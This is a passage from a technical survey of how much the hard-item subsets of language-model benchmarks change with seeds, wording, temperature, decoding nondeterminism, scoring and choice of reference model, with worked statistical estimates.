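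Consistency was only somewhat correlated with training set size across the tasks (0.41). The study covers only one model and five seeds, and modern reference models write out their answers instead of choosing a label. An earlier result gives some reason to think that the size of the effect is typical for classifiers of this kind. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* reports that Zhong and colleagues (2021) found that a new fine-tuning seed changed about 8% of predictions on MNLI, a three-answer version of the task in RTE.

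### Models pretrained several times

Fine-tuning runs share most of their training because they start from the same pretrained weights. Repeating the pretraining removes this overlap. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained 25 copies of BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, and fine-tuned each copy five times per GLUE task. Agreement on individual items depended on the seeds, and *All Roads Lead to Rome?* reports that the differences in agreement were larger on tests that differed from the training data. This is a concern for easy-to-hard experiments because the hard items often differ from the training items.

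The closest evidence for models that generate text comes from *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025). They took the five smallest sizes of Pythia, a family of language models built for research on training, and pretrained each with nine new seeds. Including the original runs, this made 50 models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions and compared each model's answers with those of the original run of the same size.

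Accuracy was steady. Only two of the 50 models stood out from the others of their size, and both had sudden jumps in training loss. Individual answers were much less steady. The team measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 if all answers match and 0 if they match only as often as chance predicts. It settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions, if the models used each option equally often, about 25% of answers would match by chance, and a κ of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer to about 62.5% of questions.

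Longer training did not increase agreement between seeds. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, probably because the models had learned little and were choosing the same wrong answers. It then fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there, even as each model's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers.

These figures can't be converted directly into a Jaccard agreement, because κ compares the chosen options and a split only compares right with wrong. If two models choose different wrong options, they disagree, but the item stays in both hard sets. Suppose both models score 50% and give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The agreement between their hard sets is at least 0.45, which occurs if they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and 37.5% of the labels then change. It can be as high as 1, with no labels changed,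 if they are wrong on exactly the same items.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that separately trained models assign to each next token, but did not follow individual items. Larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Frequent words and function words such as "the" converged more reliably than rare words and content words. A large reference model may therefore be less sensitive to its pretraining seed than the small Pythia models, although whether an answer is right often depends on content words, which converged less reliably.

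*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammatical constructions, trained models with three seeds and compared their accuracy in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training setup. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02. This is good evidence that the accuracies are stable, but each accuracy is an average over many sentence pairs, so models with similar accuracies could still have failed on different pairs.

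Item-level evidence from repeated pretraining is therefore scarce, and there is hardly any for models of the size that researchers now use to define splits. Cost is the main obstacle. Van der Wal and colleagues note that another team pretrained a model with 7 billion parameters ten times, but those models were not publicly available. In Van der Wal and colleagues' own study, the Pythia models did no better than random guessing on several tests. The hard set of such a test consists mostly of items the model happened to guess wrong, so its instability is weak evidence about how stable the split would be with a capable model.

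### Difficulty scores averaged over runs

Image classification researchers had already studied the same problem with more runs, and with graded scores instead of right and wrong labels. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, 40 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They scored the difficulty of each training image in several ways, including its average loss during training and the number of times the model learned to classify it correctly and then forgot.

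The scores varied from run to run, usually more for harder images. Kwok and colleagues therefore averaged them over five runs, repeated this with another five, and split the images in half by each average. Between 5% and 20% of the images changed sides, depending on the score. Since each hard set contains half the images, the two hard sets had a Jaccard agreement of 0.90 to 0.67. The median image's rank moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset size.

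The scores looked more stable when measured by correlation. Averages over many runs correlated strongly, even between different scores, and the lowest rank correlation was above 0.6. An average predicted a single run less well than it predicted another average, because noise in a single run is not averaged out. Different scores from the same run were sometimes closer to each other than to the averages. Loss and accuracy, for example, rose and fell together from one run to the next. Agreement between two scores from one run is therefore weak evidence that a new run would give the same split.

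A simple model converts the correlation between scores into the share of images that change sides. Suppose that scores from single runs correlate at 0.70, that noise is independent between runs, and that the scores are normally distributed. Averages over n runs then correlate at ρ = 0.70n / (1 + 0.70(n − 1)), and the share of images that move between the easy and hard halves of a median split is arccos(ρ)/π, with the angle in radians.

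| Runs averaged | Correlation between two averages | Images that change sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.98 | 7% |
| 40 | 0.99 | 5% |

The first round of averaging removes a lot of noise, but after that, halving the number of images that change sides takes about four times as many runs. Even at a correlation of 0.92, one image in eight falls on a different side of the split. The starting value of 0.70 is only an example, and real scores are less regular because harder images vary more.

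The choice of score also affects how many runs are needed. Area under the margin was among the steadiest scores that Kwok and colleagues tested. It subtracts the probability of the most likely wrong class from that of the correct class and averages the difference over training. Suppose the correct class gets 51% in one run and 49% in the next, with the rest going to one other class. The label flips from right to wrong, but the margin only moves from 0.02 to −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team also combined all the scores into a single measure of difficulty, but its splits were about as unstable as those of the average individual score, so combining scores did not remove the need for extra runs.

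Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. On four image datasets, they found that a score called prediction depth was "highly consistent" across random seeds. To calculate it, they recorded the network's representation of an image after each layer and used each representation to classify the image by its 30 nearest neighbours among the training images. The depth is the first layer from which this classification stays the same as the network's final prediction. Harder images have a greater depth.

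The two findings are compatible because a consistent ordering can still leave many items close to a cutoff. Averaging over runs also stabilizes a graded score more than it stabilizes a label. If 60% of training runs classify an image correctly, labels from two single runs will differ 48% of the time. Over 25 runs, the share of correct runs will usually lie between 40% and 80%, which is enough to place the image roughly in the middle of the difficulty range. But if an image counts as hard when fewer than half the runs are correct, this one will still be labeled hard in 15% of such 25-run sets.

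Baldock and colleagues also found that prediction depth identifies the images whose predictions depend on the seed. They trained 25 networks on the same data, measured depth in one of them and compared it with how often the other 24 agreed on a class. The networks nearly always agreed on images with a low depth and agreed less on images with a high depth. The team expected the same to hold for language models but did not test it. If it does, a researcher who can train only once could at least find out which labels another seed is likely to change.

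## Rewording the questions and changing the temperature: competition mathematics

Rewording the questions can change the split even when the reference model's weights stay fixed. In the earlier example, Qwen3-8B solved a competition problem in its original wording but not in most others. The problem, which Bao and colleagues list as harp_3818, comes from HARP, a benchmark of competition mathematics. A complex number z satisfies 12|z|² = 2|z + 2|² + |z² + 1|² + 31, and the task is to find z + 6/z among five options. The equation rearranges to (|z|² − 6)² + 4(x + 1)² = 0, where x is the real part of z, so |z|² = 6 and x = −1, and the answer is −2, option E. Bao and colleagues recorded the model's answer to each of the seven rewordings.

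| Change to the problem | Answer found in the response |
|---|---|
| Question in other words | E (correct) |
| Equation placed before the question | A |
| Equivalent notation for the equation | E (correct) |
| Outline with headings such as "Given" and "Task" | A |
| Dialogue between Alice and Bob | none |
| Answer options in a table | A |
| Chinese translation | none |

The team measures consistency as the share of pairs of versions that produce the same answer. Seven versions make 21 pairs. The two Es form one matching pair, the three As form three, and missing answers never count as a match, so consistency is 4/21, or 0.19, and inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81. The model may only have run out of tokens before stating the missing answers, so those two versions are weaker evidence than the three that produced A. The main runs used temperature 0, so ordinary sampling is unlikely to explain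 the differences.

An item can have a perfect consistency score even though its label changes with the wording. One example is harp_1008, which asks for (x + 2)² when √(x + 2) = 2. Qwen3-8B got the original wording wrong and all seven other versions right, so the item is hard in the original wording and easy in the others.

### Which items are sensitive to wording

Bao and colleagues used 500 problems from HARP and 500 from E2H-AMC, a collection from the American Mathematics Competitions, and spread both samples evenly over the range of difficulty for humans. A language model wrote the seven versions of each problem, which were checked separately for equivalence to the original. Eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters answered the original problems. The team then compared each model's inconsistency with the failure rate of the other seven.

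Models are more sensitive to wording on problems that other models fail. For the four models with complete results on each dataset, the rank correlation between wording sensitivity and other models' failures averaged 0.532 on HARP and 0.557 on E2H-AMC, and no model was below 0.474. The correlation persists among problems the model answered correctly (0.423 and 0.550) but is much weaker among those it got wrong (0.179 on average over both datasets). This suggests that the problems most likely to leave a model's easy set are those it solves but most other models fail, such as harp_3818, which six of the eight models failed. This is only a tendency, since a correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in ranks.

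The team also sampled seven answers to each unchanged problem at temperature 0.7 and measured how much they varied. This variation correlated with the other models' failure rate almost as strongly, at 0.509 and 0.508. Rewording and resampling may therefore identify many of the same problems, those where no answer is much more likely than the rest, although the correlations could also be similar if the two methods identified different problems.

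Rewording can also change whether a model answers easy questions correctly. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded science questions from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models fell by 6 to 10 points on both datasets. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. This is a weak test of whether difficulty matters, because one of the models scored 90% on ARC-Easy and 89% on ARC-Challenge.

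In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical datasets and counted the questions that switched between right and wrong after rewording. They used deterministic decoding, discarded rewordings that were too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning, and treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, but up to 23% of questions switched.

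GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, show that accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. The model scored 80.6% on the original wording and 82.1% when Faghih and colleagues took the majority answer over all wordings, but the majority answer differed from the original one on 12.7% of questions. If all of those questions changed between right and wrong, the two hard sets would have a Jaccard agreement of 0.49. Some may have changed only from one wrong answer to another, so the true agreement could be higher.

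On GSM8K, all 13 models had lower accuracy averaged over the wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, so rewording moved more items into the hard set than out of it. Imperfect rewordings may explain part of the drop. Human checkers agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of the pairs they saw, depending on the dataset, so the meaning may have changed in the other 2% to 8%.

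### What temperature does to a label

If a model gives a token probability p at temperature 1, the token's probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Lowering the temperature therefore makes the most likely token even more likely.

Suppose two items each need a one-token answer, and the correct token has probability 0.40 on both at temperature 1. The two wrong tokens have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25 on item X, and 0.45 and 0.15 on item Y.

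| Temperature | Chance of a correct answer, item X | Chance of a correct answer, item Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 24% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, X and Y are equally hard, and a single answer puts each in the hard set 60% of the time. Near temperature 0, X is always easy and Y is always hard. A researcher who repeats the measurement with greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, will get the same labels and may conclude that the split is stable. But the labels show only whether the correct token was the likeliest. They don't show that the items were equally hard at temperature 1, or that X would become hard if a rewording moved 0.06 of probability from the correct token to the one at 0.35.

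Greedy decoding is even less informative for long answers, because it picks the most likely next token rather than the most likely final result. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time, and that A leads to the right answer in 30% of cases and B in 90%. Sampled answers are then correct 54% of the time, but greedy decoding always starts with A, the worse method.

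A higher temperature also leaves more questions uncertain. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, asked Qwen2.5-7B the same 500 multiple-choice questions 30 times at two temperatures. The questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The number with a pass rate between 5% and 95% rose from 25 at temperature 0.5 to 85 at temperature 1.5.

### Different answers at temperature 0

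In practice, greedy decoding doesn't always give the same output for the same prompt either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why the order changes. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities without any random draw. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that the difference matters when the two leading tokens are nearly tied.

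*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Everything the model writes after that point can differ, because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

The team ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. They used BF16, a common low-precision number format that rounds 1.00012 to 1. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, accuracy across these combinations had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24, a math competition, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. With the more precise FP32 format, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

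The standard deviation on AIME is as large as it would be if the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems (2.7 problems, or 9.1 percentage points). Twelve runs give only a rough estimate, and the typical effect is probably smaller. The standard deviation was 4.60 points for the other reasoning model and less than 2 points for the two models that write shorter answers.

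Short answers leave less room for a small difference to grow. Ali had 24 models answer 500 multiple-choice questions in four option orders, using at most eight tokens per answer, and then repeated the run. The two leading letters were nearly tied in 5% of cases, but only 6 of the 48,000 answers changed. Ali used settings meant to make the software deterministic, so more answers might change in an ordinary run. For long answers, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives only one example, which can't show how often responses change. Qwen3-8B's response to a prompt run alone differed from the 58th token onward when the prompt ran in a batch of 8, but stayed the same in three larger batches.

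### Accuracy swings and changed labels

Many of the published results on evaluation settings are about accuracy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on AIME'24, MATH500 and the 40 problems of AMC'23. They found these effects:

- Across 20 sampling seeds, accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points. The paper calls this a standard deviation, but independent answers to 30 problems can't have one above 9.1, and its own results table has nothing above 8.9 on AIME'24. The larger values probably describe the gap between the best and worst runs.
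- Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average accuracy by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy and less stable results.
- Changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, moved it by up to 8 points.
- Models trained to follow instructions did best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat format and worst with the bare question.
- On five computer clusters, the same model's accuracy on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another.

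Chance could explain much of the 6-point difference between hardware clusters. The model that showed this difference, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs. If each cluster's result was an average of ten runs, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4.6 points even on identical hardware.

If the problems vary independently, the variance of the number of correct answers is the sum of p(1 − p) over the problems, where p is the model's probability of solving a given problem. Two runs disagree on a problem with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected number of changed labels is twice the variance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hochlehnert and colleagues used as a baseline averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, or 1.44 problems. The variance is 2.1, so about four of the 30 labels should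 change between two runs, although the totals will usually differ by only one or two. The model misses 21.4 problems on average, so the Jaccard agreement between the two sets of missed problems is (21.4 − 2.1)/(21.4 + 2.1), or 0.82.

This works for sampling noise, but separating that noise from the effect of a new prompt takes many answers per problem. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) averaged 64 runs under each setting for four models. Repeating an identical setup changed average accuracy by 0 to 1.4 points, and putting the instruction before the question rather than after changed it by less than 2 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, changing the order of the options or the position of the correct one usually changed accuracy by more than 5 points. The average p must have changed by at least that much, and individual items could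 have changed by far more in opposite directions.

### Whether a new prompt moves items together

The calculation for AIME'24 assumed that the problems vary independently. Ali tested this assumption by asking models the same questions up to 100 times. Each pass consisted of one answer to every question, and he looked for groups of questions that the models tended to answer correctly in the same passes.

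His test uses the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations between questions. This eigenvalue grows when many questions are right or wrong together. If the questions are independent, it should stay below about (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of passes. He included only questions with a pass rate between 5% and 95%. Llama-3-8B had 173 such questions in 100 passes, so the limit was 5.36, and the largest eigenvalue was 4.97. None of the 12 experiments in which every answer had its own random seed exceeded its limit. The test would often miss a group of only nine questions, so it doesn't rule out small clusters.

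Ali then put five solved examples before the questions and drew a new set of examples for each pass. For Llama-3-8B, the largest eigenvalue rose to 11.31, above the limit of 6.89. This model copied the answer letters in the examples. When more of those answers were B, it chose B more often, so questions whose correct answer was B became easier together and the others became harder. Qwen2.5-7B didn't copy letters, but two passes that shared an example still agreed more often than two that shared none.

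The number of uncertain questions also rose, from 173 to 264 for Llama-3-8B and from 43 to 93 for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of this increase may come from including examples in the prompt rather than from changing them.

A shared random seed had a similar effect for a different reason. If every question in a pass receives the same random numbers, a draw that favours B does so on every question. This raises scores on some questions and lowers them on others, so the total score looks normal while the labels change in groups.

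A prompt that favours B would leave too few questions with the answer B in the hard set, however many answers the researcher collects. Using several prompts would help cancel out the biases. Ali's questions, like HARP's, had lettered options. Letter bias can't affect problems with free-form answers, but these problems could still move together, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B.

### How much of the change comes from scoring

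Some labels change because the scoring program misreads a correct answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors explain much of the sensitivity to prompts that others have reported. They tested seven models on six datasets with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question.

The effect was largest on multiple-choice questions, where the usual method compares the probabilities of the options instead of grading a written answer. Under that method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also scored options by their probability, and found that rewording them changed some answers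 from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

A limit on answer length can have an equally large effect. When Ali limited Qwen2.5-7B to 256 tokens on 100 GSM8K problems, 55% of its responses were incomplete and accuracy was 51.0%. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy to 90.3% and reduced the number of problems with an uncertain label from 62 to 19. A researcher who used only the shorter limit would have wrongly attributed most of the instability to the model.

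Scoring is a weaker explanation for instability in mathematics. Hua and colleagues scored the MATH dataset with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and accuracy was about as steady as when a language model judged the answers. Faghih and colleagues also accepted equivalent numbers and still found that many answers changed. Their rewordings altered the question itself, which Hua and colleagues' 12 templates did not.

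The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* gives the best test of the argument, because it largely removes scoring errors. People judged one model's answers to 50 questions per dataset under all 12 templates. On 27% of all the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. This share was 32% on MATH and 48% on GPQA Diamond. For a split, these questions matter more than the 73% the team emphasises, on which the answers were all right or all wrong.

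Two templates disagree on fewer questions than all twelve do. On MATH, the agreement between templates was 0.786 by Fleiss' κ, which is read like Cohen's κ. If the model's accuracy was 80%, the labels from two templates differ on (1 − 0.786) × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 7% of questions, and their hard sets have a Jaccard agreement of about 0.71. The Jaccard agreement would be 0.74 at 70% accuracy and 0.68 at 90%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the share of MATH questions that changed at least once is roughly 21% to 46%. Even 21% is too large for better scoring to make the labels independent of the prompt.

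## Choosing another reference model: hard subsets in mathematics and medicine

Changing the reference model, unlike changing the prompt, changes the weights and training data, and the new model often writes longer or shorter answers. How much of the hard set stays the same depends on whether the same items are difficult for both models.

### Two groups of four models

Bao and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the share of their eight reference models that failed it. The models were Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-14B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 24B, OLMo-2-13B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Each model answered each problem once, at temperature 0. To find out how much the choice of models matters, the team divided the eight into two groups of four, which can be done in 35 ways, calculated each problem's difficulty within each group, and correlated the two sets of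 scores.

| | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank correlation over all 35 divisions | 0.463 | 0.818 |
| Range over all 35 divisions | 0.371 to 0.528 | 0.684 to 0.874 |
| Rank correlation, main division | 0.519 | 0.849 |
| Problems with equal difficulty in both groups, main division | 45.6% | 55.4% |
| Mean difference in difficulty, main division | 0.163 | 0.147 |

The main division, which Bao and colleagues discuss in the body of their paper, looks better than a typical division on both datasets and is close to the best of the 35 on HARP. All 35 divisions reuse the same answers, so the ranges show how much the grouping matters among these eight models but provide little evidence about other models.

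With four models, difficulty can take only five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With 500 problems, each value has 100 problems on average, so a researcher who wants the hardest 50 needs another rule to break ties. A single changed answer changes a problem's difficulty by 0.25. If every model has an independent 50% chance of failing a problem, two groups of four will give it the same difficulty only 27% of the time. If "hard" means that at least three of the four fail, the two groups will classify the problem differently 43% of the time.

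The coarse scale affects both datasets, so it can't explain why they differ. When the two groups disagree about a problem, the average gap is similar on both datasets, at 0.30 on HARP and 0.33 on E2H-AMC (last two rows of the table), or little more than one model. The correlations probably differ because the problems on E2H-AMC are more spread out in difficulty. A gap of one model is enough to reorder problems of nearly equal difficulty, but it hardly affects the order when many problems are solved by every model and many others by none.

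A rough calculation supports this. For two scores with the same mean and variance, the correlation is 1 minus the mean squared difference divided by twice the variance. If the groups never differ by more than two models, the mean squared difference is about 0.054 on both datasets. To produce the reported correlations, the difficulty scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.24 on HARP and 0.42 on E2H-AMC. (This treats rank correlations as ordinary ones.)

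The answer format may partly explain the narrower spread on HARP. Its problems have five options, while E2H-AMC asks for a written answer. If none of four models can solve a problem and each guesses at random from five options, all four fail 41% of the time and exactly one succeeds another 41% of the time. With written answers, the same problem would almost always get a difficulty of 1. Guessing therefore makes the hardest problems look easier and adds noise to their ranking. Bao and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation, for example by removing the options from HARP. Cut-off answers are an unlikely cause, since only 55 of 4,000 responses on HARP and 109 of 4,000 on E2H-AMC reached the length limit.

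Larger groups of models would agree better with each other. The earlier formula for averages over training runs also applies to averages over models, if the added models differ from one another about as much as these eight do. Given the median correlations, two groups of eight would correlate at about 0.63 on HARP and 0.90 on E2H-AMC. Reaching 0.90 on HARP would take about 42 models per group.

The same formula, run backwards, estimates how well two single models agree, which matters more for the many splits that rely on one reference model. The correlation between their right and wrong answers would be about 0.18 on HARP and 0.53 on E2H-AMC. If both models fail 30% of the problems, their hard sets would have a Jaccard agreement of about 0.27 on HARP and 0.50 on E2H-AMC. Unrelated hard sets of that size would have a Jaccard agreement of 0.18, so on HARP a second model's hard set would resemble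 the first model's only slightly more than a random set would.

### Hard sets mined with one model

In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) chose a separate hard set for each of two models. Their method trains a model on its own failed answers after a stronger model has corrected them with small edits, so they needed problems that the model being trained could not solve. They sampled 16 answers per problem at temperature 0.8 and kept a problem only if all 16 were wrong. A problem that the model solves in 5% of attempts would still be kept 44% of the time.

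| Dataset | Problems tried with Qwen3-8B | Hard for Qwen3-8B | Hard for OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7,473 | 122 | 230 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12,000 | 1,991 | 4,046 |
| SciKnowEval (science questions) | 3,721 | 1,003 | 493 |
| ToolAlpaca (calls to software tools) | 3,584 | 467 | 471 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | not given | 100 | 810 |

The team did not keep the files that recorded how many problems they tried with OLMo-2-7B, so its exact failure rates are unknown. They drew the MATH problems from a training set of 12,000, so OLMo-2-7B failed at least 34% of those it tried, compared with 17% for Qwen3-8B. By the same reasoning, it failed at least 3.1% on GSM8K, compared with 1.6% for Qwen3-8B. The counts don't show which model failed more often on SciKnowEval, ToolAlpaca or LiveCodeBench. On SciKnowEval, OLMo-2-7B has the smaller hard set,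 but its failure rate would still be higher than Qwen3-8B's 27% if the team tried fewer than about 1,830 questions with it.

These statistics give the size of each model's hard set but not how many problems the two sets share. On MATH, the Jaccard agreement could be anywhere from 0, if the sets share no problems, to 1,991/4,046, or 0.49, if every problem that is hard for Qwen3-8B is also hard for OLMo-2-7B. If both sets came from the same 12,000 problems and were unrelated, they would share about 671 problems, for an agreement of 0.13. On ToolAlpaca, the two hard sets are almost equal in size, but they could contain nearly the same tasks or entirely different ones.

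A less accurate model doesn't necessarily have a larger hard set under this rule. The reported results on held-out SciKnowEval questions imply that Qwen3-8B scored about 55% before training and OLMo-2-7B about 35%, yet OLMo-2-7B's hard set is half the size of Qwen3-8B's. OLMo-2-7B may have tried fewer questions, but its errors may also have been less consistent. If a model always answers the same 35% of questions correctly and always misses the rest, 65% of the questions are hard for it. A model with a 35% chance on every question would get the same score but almost never fail a question 16 times in a row. The SciKnowEval questions have four options, so random guessing would fail all 16 attempts at a question only 1% of the time. Most of the questions in Qwen3-8B's hard set are therefore probably ones on which it kept choosing the same wrong option or gave answers that the scoring program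 couldn't read.

The limit on answer length also has a large effect on these sets. Deshmukh and colleagues later repeated the selection on MATH with the same model, Qwen3-8B, but raised the limit from below 2,048 tokens per answer to 3,072. The hard set shrank from 1,991 problems to 628, a larger change than the twofold difference between Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B under the shorter limit. A longer limit might shrink OLMo-2-7B's hard set by a different proportion, so the twofold difference may partly reflect how many tokens each model needs to finish a solution.

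The team scored each trained model only on the hard set chosen for that model before training. This suits their purpose, because Qwen3-8B may have nothing to learn from a problem that OLMo-2-7B can't solve. But the two models' scores on "hard MATH problems" come from different sets of problems, so readers can't use them to compare the models.

### A medical hard subset chosen with GPT-4o-mini

In the next case, one model helped to choose the hard set and other models took the test. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, built a benchmark for checking medical reasoning. Each of its 6,500 test questions comes with a correct solution and a corrupted one, and the task is to mark every step of a solution as right or wrong. From these questions they selected a hard subset of 700 with four filters:

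- GPT-4o-mini answered the original medical question wrongly in all eight attempts.
- Each wrong step in the corrupted solution contains only one type of error.
- The errors leave the final answer unchanged.
- The errors have a low severity score, which depends partly on how many steps are wrong.

Nine newer models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, scored on average only 1.5 points lower on the subset than on the full test. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.4 to 72.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, at 3.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 dropped 0.2 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not drop at all. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the subset is "not a uniformly harder split".

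The filter and the test measure different abilities, so this doesn't show that questions which are hard for GPT-4o-mini are barely harder for newer models. GPT-4o-mini had to answer the questions, while the nine models had to judge the steps of a solution that someone else had written. A model can be much better at one than at the other. DeepSeek-R1 had the second-highest accuracy of the nine when answering questions from MedQA, one of the sources of the benchmark, but came seventh at judging steps. The judging scores therefore don't show how hard the newer models would find the 700 questions to answer.

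The other three filters also make the 1.5 points hard to interpret. The score, called PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most steps of one kind and rarely mislabels other steps as that kind. It also depends on how common each kind is. A model that catches 80% of wrong steps and mistakenly flags 20% of right ones has a PRMScore of 78.8 if 35% of the steps are wrong, which is close to the benchmark's average, and 76.2 if 25% are wrong. Choosing solutions with low severity scores probably lowers the share of wrong steps, which could reduce the score by more than 1.5 points even if no step became harder to judge.

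Random variation in the models' judgements is too small to explain the drop. When Zheng and colleagues ran four of the models five times on 800 questions, each model's scores varied by 0.24 to 0.39 points. Those repeats don't show how much the score depends on which 700 questions are in the subset. The corrupted solutions have about nine steps each, so chance differences between the selected questions would add a standard error of at least half a point. Eight of the nine models scored lower, but they all judged the same solutions, so an unlucky selection would have affected all of them.

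A cleaner test would keep the other three filters and compare questions that GPT-4o-mini always failed with questions it sometimes answered correctly. If the nine models also answered both groups themselves, the results would show directly whether questions that are hard for GPT-4o-mini are also hard for newer models.

### Sampling error and real differences between models

Two reference models can label the same item differently by chance or because their success probabilities differ. Collecting more answers reduces only the disagreement due to chance. The table shows how often two models' labels differ when an item counts as hard at a pass rate of 0.1 or below.

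| Success probabilities of the two models | Labels differ, 8 answers each | Labels differ, 128 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.05 | 39% | about 1% |
| 0.05 and 0.30 | 64% | about 99% |

More sampling almost eliminates disagreement in the first row, where the item is hard for both models, and makes it nearly certain in the second, where the item is hard for only one. Extra answers can therefore raise or lower the agreement between two models across a whole dataset. With enough answers, this agreement approaches the agreement between the sets of items that are truly hard for each model, which can be well below 1.

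Overall accuracy shows the same pattern. Deshmukh and colleagues used their method to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics three times with different seeds. The three models scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the same 500 MATH problems. When they sampled new answers from one fixed model, its score typically varied by only about 0.6 points. Sampling more answers would make each of the three scores more precise but would not bring them closer together.

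To separate the two causes, a researcher first needs to know how much each reference model's hard set changes when it is measured again. The longer-limit experiment with Qwen3-8B gives an estimate. Before training, the model answered each of 127 held-out hard MATH problems 16 more times and solved 15% of the problems at least once. Those problems would leave the hard set on a second measurement, which corresponds to a Jaccard agreement of about 0.74 between the two measurements. On 2,885 hard problems from four other mathematics collections, the model solved 11.4% at least once, which gives an agreement of about 0.80.

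The agreement between Qwen3-8B's and OLMo-2-7B's hard sets on MATH can't exceed 0.49, which is well below either figure, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them. The comparison is imperfect because both sets came from the shorter length limit and no repeated measurement is available for OLMo-2-7B.

Bao and colleagues calculated difficulty from a single answer per model, so the correlations between their groups can't be separated this way. They used their repeated samples at temperature 0.7 only to measure how much a model's answers varied. Some of the disagreement on HARP may come from problems on which a model's leading answers were nearly tied, since near-ties aren't visible at temperature 0. Calculating difficulty from repeated answers by all eight models would show how much of the disagreement remains.

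More answers from GPT-4o-mini would likewise give a better list of the medical questions it can't answer, but wouldn't make that list more accurate for GPT-5.4. Adding other reference models would make the split depend less on any one of them. It would also change what "hard" means, because a problem that most of the group fails may be easy for the model or person the split is supposed to represent.

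## Larger and later models: ARC-Challenge and Humanity's Last Exam

A hard set usually stays in use longer than the model that defined it. Some researchers plan for this by testing models of several sizes and defining an item's difficulty as the model size needed to solve it. Others choose the hard items once, using the models available at the time, and then test later models on them. Under both approaches, the labels remain meaningful only if roughly the same items are hard for larger and newer models.

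### The smallest model that keeps succeeding

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4-family models of several sizes on the correct labels for each task and tested them on held-out items. They set an item's difficulty at the smallest model that, along with every larger model, answers it correctly. In the earlier example, where only the second of four models fails, that is model 3. The difficulty therefore depends only on which model is the largest to fail.

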